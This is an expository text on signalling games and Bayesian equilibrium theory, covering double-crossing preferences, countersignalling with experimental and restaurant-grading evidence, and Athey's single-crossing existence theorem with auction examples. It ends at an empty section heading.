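They also find that showing the actions to more observers can leave the existing observers less well informed. For instance, if employers also began to look at the test scores, applicants would have more reason to raise them, and colleges could learn less from the same test.

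## What happens when indifference curves cross twice or the receiver has other information?

The Spence–Mirrlees condition requires higher types to have flatter indifference curves at every combination of signal and response. But able people may no longer find it easier than others to increase a signal once it is high, or they may have less to gain from a good reputation. In several plausible models, higher types therefore accept a smaller raise than lower types for increasing the signal at some levels, but need a larger one at others.

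### Where the condition fails

Kreps and Sobel name entry deterrence as one of two applications in which single crossing may fail. An established firm charges a low price to convince a potential rival that its costs are low. A price cut may be cheaper for an efficient firm, but it may also have less to fear from a rival. Suppose the cut costs an efficient firm 2 and an inefficient one 3, while keeping the rival out is worth 1.5 to the efficient firm and 4 to the inefficient one. Only the inefficient firm would then cut its price to deter entry.

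Single crossing can also fail in litigation, where a plaintiff may signal a strong case by demanding a large settlement. Suppose the defendant would certainly accept a demand of 8 but would accept a demand of 6 only half the time. A plaintiff who expects to win 4 at trial prefers to demand 8, because demanding 6 is worth only 5 on average. A plaintiff who expects to win 12 prefers to demand 6, which is worth 9 on average because it may lead to a trial. Single crossing fails because the weaker plaintiff would rather settle at either demand than go to trial, while the stronger one would rather go to trial.

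Chen, Ishida and Suen (2022), in *Signaling under Double-Crossing Preferences*, give further examples. In one, education adds to skill, but additional study eventually costs able people more, perhaps because their time is worth more. With suitable numbers, a type 1 worker with s units of education needs a raise of 2 + s per additional unit, and a type 2 worker, who is abler, needs 1 + 4s. The abler worker needs the smaller raise below s = 1/3 and the larger raise above it.

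In another example, startup founders need a good reputation to raise money and recruit staff. Reputation matters most to founders of medium ability, because the weakest will probably fail and the strongest will probably succeed whatever others think of them. In a third example, founders signal by persisting with a risky project. Able founders learn faster whether a project is promising, so a lack of success discourages them sooner.

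### The double-crossing condition

Chen and colleagues' main example adds a test to the education model. A worker of type θ passes with probability θ. Those who pass earn λ, whatever employers infer from their education. Those who fail earn λr, where r is their reputation, meaning the type that employers expect after seeing their signal s. The worker's payoff is

λ[θ + (1 − θ)r] − (s/θ + s²/2),

and the slope of the indifference curve is

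m = (1/θ + s) / [λ(1 − θ)].

Higher ability lowers the cost of the signal, which makes the indifference curve flatter. But it also makes the curve steeper, because the worker needs a good reputation if they fail the test, and a more able worker is less likely to fail. For λ = 100, two of the types compare as follows.

| Signal | Slope for type 0.2 | Slope for type 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.063 | 0.042 |
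| 5 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 10 | 0.188 | 0.208 |

Preferences have the *double-crossing property* if, for every pair of types, a *dividing line* splits the diagram into two parts. To its left, the usual single-crossing condition holds. To its right, the reverse condition holds, so the higher type needs the larger raise. For types 0.2 and 0.4, the line is at s = 5. Two of their indifference curves can touch there or cross twice, once on each side. In general, the line for types θ and θ′ in this example is at

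s = (1 − θ − θ′) / (θθ′).

Chen and colleagues also assume that the dividing line moves left when either type rises. Equivalently, at any point in the diagram, the slope of the indifference curve has at most one low point as the type rises. The type with the flattest curve may therefore lie between the lowest and highest types. In the example, that type is about 0.29 when the signal is 5 and 0.25 when the signal is 8.

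### Why high types cannot all separate

Suppose λ = 100 and types run from 0.1 to 0.5. As in the standard model, the lowest type in a separating equilibrium would send 0, and signals would rise from there at the rate 1/m. At about type 0.34, the signal reaches 2.87, on the dividing line between this type and its closest neighbours. A slightly higher type would need a larger raise than type 0.34 would to go beyond that signal. It would therefore rather imitate type 0.34, and separation breaks down.

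If the highest type were 0.3, all types would separate in the usual way, because the highest signal would be 2.43, below the dividing line of 4.44 for type 0.3 and its neighbours. Preferences would still have the double-crossing property, but no type would send a signal high enough for it to matter.

When indifference curves cross twice, D1 no longer rules out every pool. D1 requires the receiver to attribute an unexpected signal to the types most willing to send it. For a signal slightly above a pool, that is the pool's member with the flattest indifference curve. Under single crossing, this member is the highest type, which therefore gains by deviating. But if the curves cross twice, it may be a middle type that is no better than the pool's average.

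For example, when λ = 100 and types are spread evenly between 0.1 and 0.5, there is an equilibrium in which types below 0.2 separate and the rest send a signal of about 2.87. The pool's reputation is its average type, 0.35. Employers would attribute a slightly higher signal to type 0.34, so no one gains by sending it. They would attribute a slightly lower signal to type 0.2, which has the steepest indifference curve in the pool.

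The separating types' signals are at most 1.15, so no one sends a signal between 1.15 and 2.87. There is a gap because type 0.2's reputation jumps from 0.2 to 0.35 when it joins the pool. This raises its payoff by 100 × 0.8 × 0.15 = 12, and the jump in its signal lowers its payoff by the same amount. A pool at a cap has a gap below it for the same reason, but here signals have no external cap.

### Pools on both sides of a peak

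Chen and colleagues' Theorem 1 describes every equilibrium that satisfies D1. Types below some threshold θ₀ separate. Above θ₀, the signal rises with type to a peak and then falls, and types on opposite sides of the peak send the same signal in pairs. Type θ₀ shares its signal with the highest type. The signal may also be flat over some intervals of types, which then pool. Full separation and the single pool in the example are special cases.

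A pool may therefore consist of two types with a gap between them. For example, types 0.2 and 0.5 might both send signal 3 while the types between them send higher signals. This violates both contiguity and monotonicity.

Where signals vary continuously, two types can share a signal only if their indifference curves have the same slope at that signal. Otherwise, one of them would gain by sending a slightly higher or lower signal. Types 0.2 and 0.5 have the same slope at s = 3, and types 0.25 and 0.42 have the same slope at about s = 3.1. No third type can share a signal with such a pair, because at most two types can have the same slope at any point.

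To see why the signal rises and then falls, suppose instead that it falls and then rises somewhere above θ₀. Since the signal is continuous there, we can find types θ₁ < θ₂ < θ₃ where θ₃ sends the highest signal of the three and θ₂ the lowest.

1. Type θ₁ sends a higher signal than θ₂. If θ₁'s signal were to the left of their dividing line, single crossing would make θ₂ prefer it too. The signal must therefore be to the right of the line.
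2. Type θ₃ sends a higher signal than θ₁. If θ₁'s signal were to the right of their dividing line, the reverse condition would make θ₃ prefer θ₁'s signal to its own. The signal must therefore be to the left of the line.
3. The dividing line for θ₁ and θ₃ is thus to the right of the line for θ₁ and θ₂. But the line is supposed to move to the left when one of the types rises.

### Constructing the equilibrium

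Chen and colleagues prove that such an equilibrium exists for any smooth distribution of types with a positive density. They construct it from the peak outwards. Let θ be a type on the rising side, p(θ) its partner on the falling side, σ(θ) their shared signal and τ(θ) their reputation. If f is the density of types, three equations determine how these change:

- p′(θ) = f(θ)(θ − τ) / [f(p)(p − τ)], so that the reputation follows from Bayes' rule;
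- σ′(θ) = τ′(θ) / m(σ, τ, θ), so that no type gains by imitating its neighbours;
- m(σ, τ, θ) = m(σ, τ, p), so that the partners' curves have the same slope.

To begin the construction, one guesses which type is at the peak and solves the equations toward lower values of θ. If the signal would stop falling along the way, two intervals of types pool at one signal until pairing can resume. The process ends when θ's partner is the highest type, and that θ is the threshold θ₀. If type θ₀ is not indifferent between the pool and its own separating signal, one changes the guess and repeats.

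These equations prevent types only from imitating their neighbours, but pairing extends the result to other types. On the rising side, the usual argument from single crossing applies. On the falling side, each type's indifference curve touches its partner's at their shared signal and lies above it everywhere else, so if the lower partner does not want to imitate some other type, neither does the higher partner.

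Whether types form pairs or one large pool depends on their distribution. With λ = 100 and types spread evenly, Chen and colleagues' construction gives a single pool. If high types are scarce enough, it gives pairs. D1 no longer guarantees a unique equilibrium outcome.

Higher stakes also change which types separate, whereas in the standard model they only stretch the signals. When λ rises from 50 to 100 in the example, fewer types separate. Once λ reaches about 622, all types can pool at any signal between 4.44 and 8. In a companion paper, Chen, Ishida and Suen (2022) find that under D1 the signal also rises and then falls when there are finitely many types.

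### Other patterns of crossing

Signals can rise and then fall even if no two indifference curves cross twice. Chen and colleagues discuss a model by Araujo, Gottlieb and Moreira in which workers differ in intelligence and perseverance, and the cost of schooling is inversely proportional to the product of the two. Employers also see an interview score that depends on the sum of the traits. If the score weights the traits equally, a worker with intelligence 3 and perseverance 7 has the same score and cost of schooling as one with intelligence 7 and perseverance 3. These two workers have identical indifference curves and choose the same amount of schooling. A worker with 5 of each gets the same score but has a lower cost of schooling.

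Indifference curves can also cross three times. Jiang's *Costly Persuasion by a Partially Informed Sender* (2024) studies senders who choose a public experiment, such as an entrepreneur who builds a prototype to convince an investor. Good news may be expensive if, for example, the entrepreneur pays engineers a bonus for each feature that works. Entrepreneurs with better prospects expect to pay more bonuses, so a more informative experiment costs them more. If good news is expensive enough compared with bad news, single crossing fails and pooling can survive the D1 refinement. In some of these equilibria, the investor learns less than if the entrepreneur had no private information.

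### Countersignalling

Employers often have other information about applicants, such as references. Feltovich, Harbaugh and To (2002) show in *Too cool for school?* that the best applicants may then signal less than middling ones, a pattern they call *countersignalling*.

In their example, low, medium and high types have productivities of 400, 700 and 900, and low and high types are equally common. Medium and high types had good grades at school and can mention them at no cost, whereas low types would have to lie and might be caught. The employer will also get a reference from a former boss. High types expect a good reference, low types expect a bad one, and medium types are equally likely to get either.

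Suppose that only medium types mention their grades. The employer pays 700 to an applicant who mentions them. If an applicant does not, the employer relies on the reference and pays 900 if it is good and 400 if it is bad. The second column below shows what each type can expect. The third shows the same when references are less reliable, so that a quarter of high types get a bad one and a quarter of low types get a good one.

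| Type | Expected wage without mentioning grades | The same with less reliable references | Wage after mentioning grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 400 | 587.5 | 700 |
| Medium | 650 | 650 | 700 |
| High | 900 | 712.5 | 700 |

Medium types mention their grades because the risk of a bad reference is too great. High types do better by saying nothing, even when references are less reliable. Low types also stay silent if they expect to lose at least 300 by lying, or 112.5 in the second case.

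Signalling costs still satisfy single crossing here. But the proof that higher types send higher signals also assumes that all types expect the same wage from a given signal, and the expected wage for staying silent rises with type. With reliable references, mentioning grades raises the expected wage by 300 for a low type and 50 for a medium type, and lowers it by 200 for a high type. High types would therefore stay silent even if they enjoyed mentioning their grades, as long as the enjoyment was worth less than 200 to them.

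More generally, Feltovich and colleagues find that countersignalling is possible when the other information distinguishes high types from low types well but medium types from low types poorly. A fully separating equilibrium also always exists, because the other information makes no difference once the signal reveals the type.

The usual restrictions on beliefs do not always rule out countersignalling, because the other information already partly distinguishes high types from low types, so high types gain less by leaving the pool. If the countersignalling equilibrium with the least signalling passes the intuitive criterion, every type does better in it than in any fully separating equilibrium. Low types benefit from pooling with high types, so they have less reason to imitate medium types, who can therefore signal less. But employers learn less than under full separation.

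Raising the cost of the signal can lead high types to use it, because if the higher cost makes medium types stop signalling, high types can no longer distinguish themselves from medium types by staying silent.

With a continuum of types, the pattern can be less regular than in Chen and colleagues' theorem. In one example from Feltovich and colleagues, types are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the receiver sees each type with some random error, and sending a signal s costs type θ an amount s/θ³. Types below about 0.52 and above about 0.96 pool by sending nothing, while those in between send θ⁴/4, as they would under full separation.

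### A laboratory test

Feltovich and colleagues tested countersignalling with students, mostly undergraduates at the University of Pittsburgh. In each round, 16 participants drew types and chose between a good grade and a bad one. They learned their test result only after choosing. A computer then paid each participant the average productivity of everyone with the same grade and test result.

The experiment used two games, each played in four sessions, usually of 12 rounds. In the first game, every type had an even chance of passing the test, so the result was uninformative. In the second, high types always passed, medium types passed half the time and low types always failed. High and medium types both choose good grades in the only equilibrium of the first game, but only medium types do in the only equilibrium of the second. High types received a bonus of 25 for good grades, which made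 countersignalling by forgoing them less attractive.

| | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants per round | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Productivity | 900 | 700 | 400 |
| Cost of a good grade | −25 | 25 | 350 |
| Good grades, uninformative test, rounds 1–3 | 98% | 77% | 25% |
| Good grades, uninformative test, rounds 10–12 | 95% | 95% | 23% |
| Good grades, informative test, rounds 1–3 | 98% | 80% | 13% |
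| Good grades, informative test, rounds 10–12 | 56% | 75% | 4% |

High types almost always chose good grades at first. By round 12, only 44 per cent still did in the game with the informative test, compared with 92 per cent in the other game. The difference between the games in rounds 10–12 was statistically significant.

The evidence that high types signalled less than medium types within the same game is weaker. In rounds 10–12, the difference was not quite significant across individuals (p = 0.064) and not significant across sessions. Medium types also chose good grades less often when the test was informative, which the theory does not predict. This may have slowed learning. When the other high types chose good grades, a high type gained by choosing a bad one only if at least seven of the eight medium types chose good grades, which happened in 18 of 48 rounds. Because a computer set the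 wages, the experiment could not show whether human employers would recognise a countersignal.

### Later evidence

A later experiment, reported in Szekely and Gambetta's *Does information about toughness decrease fighting?* (2020), found no countersignalling. Male participants held a painful sitting position against a wall, first for money and then as a signal to potential opponents. In one group, opponents saw a noisy grade from the first sit as well as the grade from the second. The theory predicted that the toughest third of this group would signal less than the middle third, but they held the second sit about 29 seconds longer (p = 0.094). Tougher participants also held the second sit longer when their opponents would see neither grade, so the length of that sit may have reflected more than strategic signalling.

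From October 2011, restaurants in Maricopa County, Arizona, could choose before each routine inspection whether to have a letter grade posted online. The detailed results appeared online either way, so customers had another source of information. In *Incomplete Disclosure*, Bederson, Jin and colleagues (2016) found that restaurants agreed to a grade in 58 per cent of inspections. Restaurants that earned an A were more likely to have agreed than those that earned a B, but among the A restaurants, those with better past inspections and Yelp reviews were less likely to have agreed.

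Bederson and colleagues attribute this pattern to countersignalling, after considering other explanations such as inattentive customers and competition. The evidence is indirect because restaurants were not randomly assigned different reputations. Harbaugh and To's *False Modesty* applies a similar idea to academics, who may leave out the title "Professor" so they don't seem too eager to impress. In their model, withholding good news can be an equilibrium if the standard for the news is easy to meet or people already expect the sender to be good.

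### Is single crossing a fair default?

Signals can remain partly ordered by type when indifference curves cross twice. In Chen and colleagues' equilibria, signals never fall as type rises below the peak, and a receiver can still identify the types that separate. Above the threshold, however, a higher signal may come from a lower type, so knowing only which of two people signalled more may not reveal which is the higher type.

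In slides for a 2020 talk, Chen, Ishida and Suen call single crossing one of the "gold standard" assumptions of economics, reasonable at first glance and easy to work with. Recent theory still relies on it, including Zeng's work on choosing among equilibria. It is often plausible that able people find additional study easier. If the condition fails only at signals far above those people would send, its usual predictions remain correct, as they do in the test example when the highest type is 0.3.

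Single crossing can fail after small, realistic changes to a model, such as adding a test or letting education improve skill, and this is the main argument against assuming it by default. These changes matter most for high types, who are often the ones receivers want to identify. Single crossing is therefore a safer assumption when receivers have little other information and all types value a better response about equally. Where references, tests or reputations already distinguish the best people from the worst, it needs a separate justification, even if signalling is clearly easier for the best people.

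## When does single crossing guarantee an equilibrium in monotone strategies?

In most of the games so far, only the sender had a type. In an auction, every bidder has private information about the object's value, and each bidder's best bid depends on how the others bid. Firms that set prices without knowing each other's costs are in a similar position. Games like these may have no equilibrium in *pure strategies*, which assign one action to each type without randomising. Athey's theorem uses single crossing to guarantee a pure-strategy equilibrium in which no player's action falls as that player's type rises.

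### A game without a pure-strategy equilibrium

Players can often use their private types in place of deliberate randomization. In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. If the choices match, player 2 pays player 1 a dollar, and otherwise no money changes hands. Suppose each player also has a type, drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, that has no effect on payoffs. If both players choose heads when their type is above 1/2 and tails otherwise, each faces an opponent who is equally likely to choose either side, so neither can do better. Radner and Rosenthal (1982), in *Private Information and Pure-Strategy Equilibria*, proved more generally that with finitely many players and actions, a pure-strategy equilibrium exists if each player's private information has an *atomless* distribution and is independent of everyone else's information and payoffs. A distribution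 is atomless if no single type has positive probability.

They also gave examples in which correlated types rule out an equilibrium in pure strategies. In one that Athey describes, the players again play matching pennies, but the pair of types (θ₁, θ₂) is uniformly distributed over the triangle 0 ≤ θ₁ ≤ θ₂ ≤ 1, so player 1 knows that θ₂ is equally likely to be anywhere between θ₁ and 1.

1. Either player can make the average payment 50 cents by tossing a coin, so the average payment in any equilibrium must be exactly 50 cents.
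2. Every type of player 1 can expect at least 50 cents by choosing the side that player 2 is more likely to choose, given θ₁. Since the overall average is 50 cents, almost no type can expect more. For almost every θ₁, player 2 must therefore be equally likely to choose heads or tails when θ₂ is above θ₁.
3. The types of player 2 that choose heads must then fill half of every interval from θ₁ to 1, and so half of every interval, however short. No set of types can do this. Around almost any type that chooses heads, the types that choose heads fill nearly all of a short enough interval.

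An equilibrium in which players randomise still exists. But He, Sun and colleagues (2021) note in *Characterization of equilibrium existence and purification in general Bayesian games* that people rarely use randomising devices to make decisions, and that applied work usually looks for pure strategies. They also recount an example by Khan, Rath and Sun with independent types and continuous payoffs, where each player can choose any number from −1 to 1. It has no pure-strategy equilibrium either, so independence does not guarantee one when players have a continuum of actions.

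### Athey's condition

Let player i have type θᵢ and choose action aᵢ, and let αⱼ be the strategy of each opponent j. Player i's expected payoff is

Uᵢ(aᵢ, θᵢ) = E[uᵢ(aᵢ, α₋ᵢ(θ₋ᵢ), θ) | θᵢ],

where α₋ᵢ(θ₋ᵢ) lists the opponents' actions and θ lists everyone's types. The type θᵢ can matter in two ways. It may affect the payoff directly, and it may change what player i believes about the opponents' types, and hence about their actions.

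*Athey's single-crossing condition* requires that, for every player i, Uᵢ has the single-crossing property in aᵢ and θᵢ whenever all of i's opponents use monotone strategies. It places no restriction on Uᵢ when an opponent uses a non-monotone strategy.

Matching pennies on the triangle fails the condition. Let heads be the higher action, and suppose player 1 chooses heads when θ₁ is above 0.25. Given θ₂, θ₁ is uniformly distributed between 0 and θ₂, so player 1 is more likely to choose heads than tails only if θ₂ exceeds 0.5. Player 2 wants to avoid a match, so player 2 chooses heads when θ₂ is below 0.5 and tails when it is above. Relabelling player 2's actions would make this reply increasing, but player 1, who wants to match, would then have decreasing replies.

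Athey's Theorem 1 guarantees a pure-strategy equilibrium in which every player's strategy is monotone if the single-crossing condition holds, each player has finitely many actions, the joint distribution of types has a bounded density, and expected payoffs exist and are finite. Types may be correlated, and a player's payoff may depend directly on the other players' types.

### The proof: strategies as lists of jump points

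The goal of the proof is to find monotone strategies that are best replies to one another. If all opponents use monotone strategies, player i's decision problem has the single-crossing property. By Milgrom and Shannon's theorem, the set of best actions is then nondecreasing in θᵢ in the strong set order, so player i has at least one monotone best reply.

With finitely many actions A₀ < A₁ < … < A_M, a monotone strategy is a step function. Its *jump points* x₁ ≤ x₂ ≤ … ≤ x_M determine the strategy everywhere except at those points, where x_m is the type at which the player first chooses A_m or something higher. If the player skips an action, two jump points coincide. What the player does exactly at a jump point does not matter to the opponents, because a single type has probability zero. We can therefore search over short lists of numbers instead of functions.

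The next step is to show that the lists that describe best replies form a convex set, meaning that a weighted average of two optimal lists is also optimal. This needs proof because the average can assign a type an action that neither original strategy gave it. For example, if a player has a low, a middle and a high action, the average of two monotone best replies can assign the middle action to a type that plays low in one and high in the other.

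| Strategy | First jump | Second jump | Action of type 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First best reply | 0.2 | 0.4 | high |
| Second best reply | 0.6 | 0.8 | low |
| Average of the two | 0.4 | 0.6 | middle |

Type 0.5 is indifferent between high and low, and single crossing makes the middle action just as good. Since both original strategies are best replies, middle is optimal for type 0.3 under the first and low is optimal for type 0.5 under the second. Under single crossing, the set of optimal actions rises with type in the strong set order, so the larger of these two actions, middle, must also be optimal for the higher type, 0.5. Without single crossing, types between 0.4 and 0.6 might like the two extremes equally and the middle action less. Both original strategies would still be monotone best replies, but their average would not be a best reply.

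*On the Existence of Monotone Pure-Strategy Equilibria in Bayesian Games* (Reny, 2011) observes that nearly all the effort in proofs of this kind goes into showing that the set of monotone best replies is convex. It also observes that these proofs use single crossing both to obtain monotone best replies and to make the set of them convex. Reny's own later theorem does not use single crossing to establish convexity.

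Kakutani's fixed-point theorem completes the argument. It applies to a rule that assigns to each point of a compact, convex set a nonempty, convex subset of that set, provided that limits of best replies are best replies to the limiting strategies. This condition holds because the type distribution has no atoms, so a slight move in an opponent's jump point changes that opponent's action with only small probability, and expected payoffs change only slightly. The theorem then yields a list of jump points for each player that is a best reply to the others' lists.

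### An auction with two possible bids

Suppose two bidders have values drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Each may bid 0 or 0.25. The higher bidder wins and pays their own bid, and a coin toss decides ties.

Suppose the opponent bids 0.25 when their value exceeds x, and 0 otherwise. A bid of 0 wins only if the opponent also bids 0 and loses the coin toss, which has probability x/2. A bid of 0.25 wins for certain against a bid of 0 and half the time against a bid of 0.25, so its probability of winning is (1 + x)/2. For a bidder of value θ, the gain from the higher bid is

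(1 + x)/2 × (θ − 1/4) − (x/2)θ = θ/2 − (1 + x)/8.

This rises with θ for every x, so Athey's condition holds. The gain is zero at θ = (1 + x)/4, which is therefore the best jump point in reply to x. If x₁ and x₂ are the two bidders' jump points, an equilibrium requires

x₁ = (1 + x₂)/4 and x₂ = (1 + x₁)/4,

and the only solution is x₁ = x₂ = 1/3. A bidder with a value of exactly 1/3 expects 1/18 from either bid, as a chance of 1/6 to gain 1/3 or a chance of 2/3 to gain 1/12.

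Repeatedly replacing x with the best reply to it also leads to this equilibrium. Starting from 1, the jump points are 0.5, 0.375, 0.344 and so on, approaching 1/3. In larger games this procedure may not converge, and Athey reports that it did not seem to in numerical trials. Moving only part of the way to the best reply at each step worked better, as did standard methods for solving systems of equations. Such computations can help predict the effect of a merger between bidders, which often leaves an auction with unequal bidders and no formula for the equilibrium.

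### From finitely many actions to a continuum

If players can choose any action in an interval, a strategy may need infinitely many jump points, so the proof above does not apply directly. Athey instead considers a sequence of games with finer and finer grids of actions. Each game has a monotone equilibrium by Theorem 1, and the remaining task is to show that these equilibria approach an equilibrium of the game with a continuum of actions.

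In the auction example, finer grids have the following symmetric equilibria.

| Available bids | Values at which the bid rises |
|---|---|
| Multiples of 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Multiples of 1/8 | 3/17, 3/7, 3/5 |
| Any amount | continuously, with a bid of half the value |

By Helly's selection theorem, any sequence of monotone functions that stay within fixed bounds has a subsequence that converges to a monotone function. A sequence of non-monotone strategies may have no convergent subsequence. For example, if a player alternates between heads and tails on ever shorter intervals of types, their behaviour approaches a coin toss, but the strategies do not converge to any pure strategy.

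If payoffs are also continuous in actions, the limit is an equilibrium. Suppose some type preferred another action to the one that the limiting strategies prescribe. A fine enough grid would include that action or one very close to it, and by continuity the type would prefer it there too, contradicting equilibrium in the finite game. So with continuous payoffs, Athey's condition also guarantees a monotone equilibrium for a continuum of actions. *Pure-Strategy Equilibria in Bayesian Games* (He and Sun, 2018) describes taking the limit of finite games in this way as the standard procedure for finding monotone equilibria.

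Athey's working paper extended both steps to strategies that may change direction, provided the number of changes is bounded and best replies stay within the same bound. This extension needs a stronger assumption, that almost every type has only one best action. Even this version does not cover matching pennies on the triangle, because player 1 wants to copy any strategy of player 2, who wants to reverse any strategy of player 1.

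### Ties in auctions

Auction payoffs are not continuous. If an opponent bids exactly b with positive probability, the chance of winning jumps when a bid rises from just below b to just above it. The limit argument could then fail. Suppose that on each grid, some types of bidder 1 bid one step below b while some types of bidder 2 bid b, and that bidder 1's bid never wins. Bidder 1 is willing to make this bid even if the object is worth less than b, since it costs nothing. As the steps shrink to zero, bidder 1's bid approaches b. In the limit the bidders tie, and bidder 1 sometimes wins and pays more than the object is worth.

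Athey deals with this in two stages. The first uses a modified auction in which each bidder's lowest types, a small fraction δ, must stay out. Every bid then has some chance of winning, so nobody makes a bid that would leave them worse off on average if it won. The second stage lets δ shrink to zero, and the equilibria of the modified auction approach an equilibrium of the original finite auction that keeps this property.

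The second stage shows that two bidders cannot both bid b with positive probability in the limit. If they did, then on a fine enough grid, most of one bidder's types bidding near b could outbid all of the other's types bidding near b by raising their bids very slightly. This would noticeably increase their probability of winning at negligible cost, so they would not stay near b. A single bidder may still bid some amount with positive probability, but this affects the payoffs of too few opposing types to matter.

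This argument also requires that, when opponents use monotone strategies, a bidder's expected gain from winning at a given price rises with the bidder's type and does not fall if the bidder learns that a higher bid was needed to win. This assumption holds automatically if bidders know their own values. The resulting theorem covers first-price auctions and *all-pay* auctions, in which losers also pay their bids, and allows bidders to differ in their attitudes to risk, their distributions of values and the reserve prices they face. It still requires the single-crossing condition, which Reny and Zamir (2004) show can fail in first-price auctions.

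### Which payoffs satisfy the condition?

Athey's condition refers to expected payoffs, which depend on strategies. To make it easier to check, Athey gives sufficient conditions on payoffs and on the distribution of types. Most of these assume that types are *affiliated*, meaning that their joint density is log-supermodular. Roughly, a high type for one player makes high types for the others more likely. Independent types are a special case.

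By Theorem 3, the condition holds if types are affiliated and payoffs are supermodular, so that a player's gain from a higher action never falls when another player's action or any player's type rises. For example, suppose two firms choose between an old and a new data format. Each gets 1 if they choose the same format, and a firm of type θ gets an extra 0.1θ from the new one. If P is the probability that the other firm chooses the new format, the gain from choosing it is

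P − (1 − P) + 0.1θ = 2P − 1 + 0.1θ.

A firm with a higher type expects the other firm's type to be higher too. So if the other firm's strategy is monotone, P never falls as θ rises, and the gain always rises.

Correlation can have the opposite effect when actions are substitutes. Suppose each firm's type θ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the two firms' types lie in the same half of this range with probability 0.8. Entering a market is worth θ to a firm that enters alone and θ − 1 if its rival enters too. If the rival enters when its type is above 0.5, a firm of type 0.4 expects 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 from entering, while a firm of type 0.6 expects 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, so the lower type enters and the higher type stays out. If the types were independent, each firm would expect its rival to enter with probability 0.5, and only firms with types above 0.5 would want to enter.

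Athey points out that reversing the order of one player's actions makes a two-player game with substitutes supermodular. But in the entry game, one would also have to reverse the order of that player's types, so the original types would have to be independent or negatively related.

Theorem 4 assumes nonnegative, log-supermodular payoffs instead of supermodular ones. It suits games in which firms selling different products compete on price, because profit is the margin multiplied by the quantity sold. For example, suppose a firm's type is its unit cost, and raising its price from 2 to 3 would cut its sales from 1 unit to 0.4. The higher price would reduce profit from 1 to 0.8 if the unit cost is 1, but increase it from 0.5 to 0.6 if the unit cost is 1.5. Only the firm with the higher cost therefore raises its price.

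Ratios work better than differences here because a rival's price affects the scale of a firm's sales. Suppose a rival's higher price multiplied the firm's sales by ten at both of the firm's own prices. The low-cost firm's loss from raising its price would grow from 0.2 to 2, which violates increasing differences, but the ratio of the two profits would remain 0.8. For demand to be log-supermodular, a rival's higher price must not make a firm's customers proportionally more sensitive to the firm's own price. Athey notes that several commonly used demand functions have this property.

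An older result by Xavier Vives covers supermodular games but not these pricing games. It guarantees that a pure-strategy equilibrium exists, but not that higher types choose higher actions.

### Signals blurred by noise

The same approach applies to some signalling games in which the receiver sees the sender's action imperfectly. In one version of limit pricing, a potential entrant sees the market price, which depends on both the incumbent's output and random shocks to demand. This noisy observation of the incumbent's output serves as the entrant's type.

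Suppose, as in the last section, that a price cut costs an efficient incumbent 2 and an inefficient one 3. Suppose also that keeping the entrant out is worth 5 to either incumbent, and that the cut raises the probability of this by 0.5. The expected benefit is 2.5, so only the efficient incumbent cuts its price. If stronger demand shocks reduced the increase in probability to 0.3, the expected benefit would be 1.5 and neither incumbent would cut its price.

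If efficient incumbents charge less and a low observed price is relatively more likely after a low intended price, the entrant has more reason to stay out when it sees a low price. The entrant, like the incumbent, therefore has a monotone reply when the other player's strategy is monotone. If demand shocks could also produce any observed price whatever the incumbent did, Bayes' rule would always determine the entrant's beliefs, whereas in ordinary signalling games it does not determine beliefs after unexpected signals.

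Many noisy signalling games fall under Theorem 3 or 4. For other two-player games, Athey's Theorem 5 assumes that types are affiliated and that every combination of types is possible, and it places weaker conditions on payoffs. A player's gain from a higher action must never fall as the player's own type rises. As the other player's type or action rises, the gain may go up and down, but it must never change from positive to negative.

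### Some equilibrium or every equilibrium?

Under the Spence–Mirrlees condition, *every* equilibrium of a standard signalling game is monotone. Athey's theorem guarantees only that at least one monotone equilibrium exists, and there may also be non-monotone equilibria.

The example of two firms choosing a data format shows why. Suppose again that their types lie in the same half of the range with probability 0.8. In one equilibrium, firms with types above 0.5 choose the new format and the rest choose the old one. In a second equilibrium, these choices are reversed. There, a firm in the lower half expects the other firm to choose the new format with probability 0.8, so it gains at least 0.6 by doing the same. A firm in the upper half puts this probability at 0.2 and would lose at least 0.5 by choosing the new format, even though it values that format more than firms in the lower half do.

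This game meets all the assumptions of Theorem 3. The reversed equilibrium is possible because Athey's condition restricts a firm's incentives only when the other firm's strategy is monotone, and here neither firm plays a monotone strategy. Exceptions also arise from ties between best actions, as in Milgrom and Shannon's theorem.

Mason and Valentinyi (2007), in *The Existence and Uniqueness of Monotone Pure Strategy Equilibrium in Bayesian Games*, give stronger conditions that rule out non-monotone equilibria. Whatever strategies the opponents use, a player's gain from a higher action must rise with the player's type at a rate of at least φ₁ per unit of action. Every best reply is then monotone, and so is every equilibrium. They also assume that when opponents' jump points move by some distance, the gain per unit of action changes by at most φ₂ times that distance. If φ₂ is less than φ₁,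 the game has exactly one equilibrium, because a change in one player's strategy leads to a smaller change in the other's best reply.

The auction with bids of 0 and 0.25 satisfies both conditions. The gain from the higher bid is θ/2 − (1 + x)/8, where x is the probability that the opponent bids 0, whatever strategy the opponent uses. Dividing by the difference between the bids, 0.25, gives φ₁ = 2 and φ₂ = 1/2, so the equilibrium with jump points at 1/3 is the only one. The data-format game fails the first condition because a firm's own type adds at most 0.1 to its gain from the new format, while what it expects the other firm to do can change that gain by more than 1.

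## How far do the existence theorems reach, and what do they not promise?

Athey's theorem applies when each player's type and action are single numbers, which rules out many auctions. For example, a bidder who wants two units of a good may value the second less than the first and submit a separate bid for each. Later theorems cover such games and make weaker assumptions, but they still guarantee only that some monotone equilibrium exists. That equilibrium may depend on bids that no sensible bidder would make, and it may be hard to find.

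### Types and actions with several components

When types have several components, one type is higher than another only if it is at least as high in every component. Types (3, 1) and (2, 2) are therefore unranked, and monotonicity does not restrict how their actions compare. Actions with several components are partially ordered in the same way.

McAdams (2003), in *Isotone Equilibrium in Games of Incomplete Information*, proved that a monotone equilibrium still exists if types are atomless, each player has finitely many actions, and each player's expected payoff meets two conditions whenever the opponents use monotone strategies. The payoff must have the single-crossing property in the player's own action and type, and it must be quasi-supermodular in the player's own action, the condition Milgrom and Shannon add for choices with several components.

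If types are independent, both conditions follow from assumptions about each player's own action and type alone. The components of the action must be complements, and the gain from a higher action must never fall as the player's type rises. Different players' actions may still be substitutes.

### Joining best replies instead of averaging them

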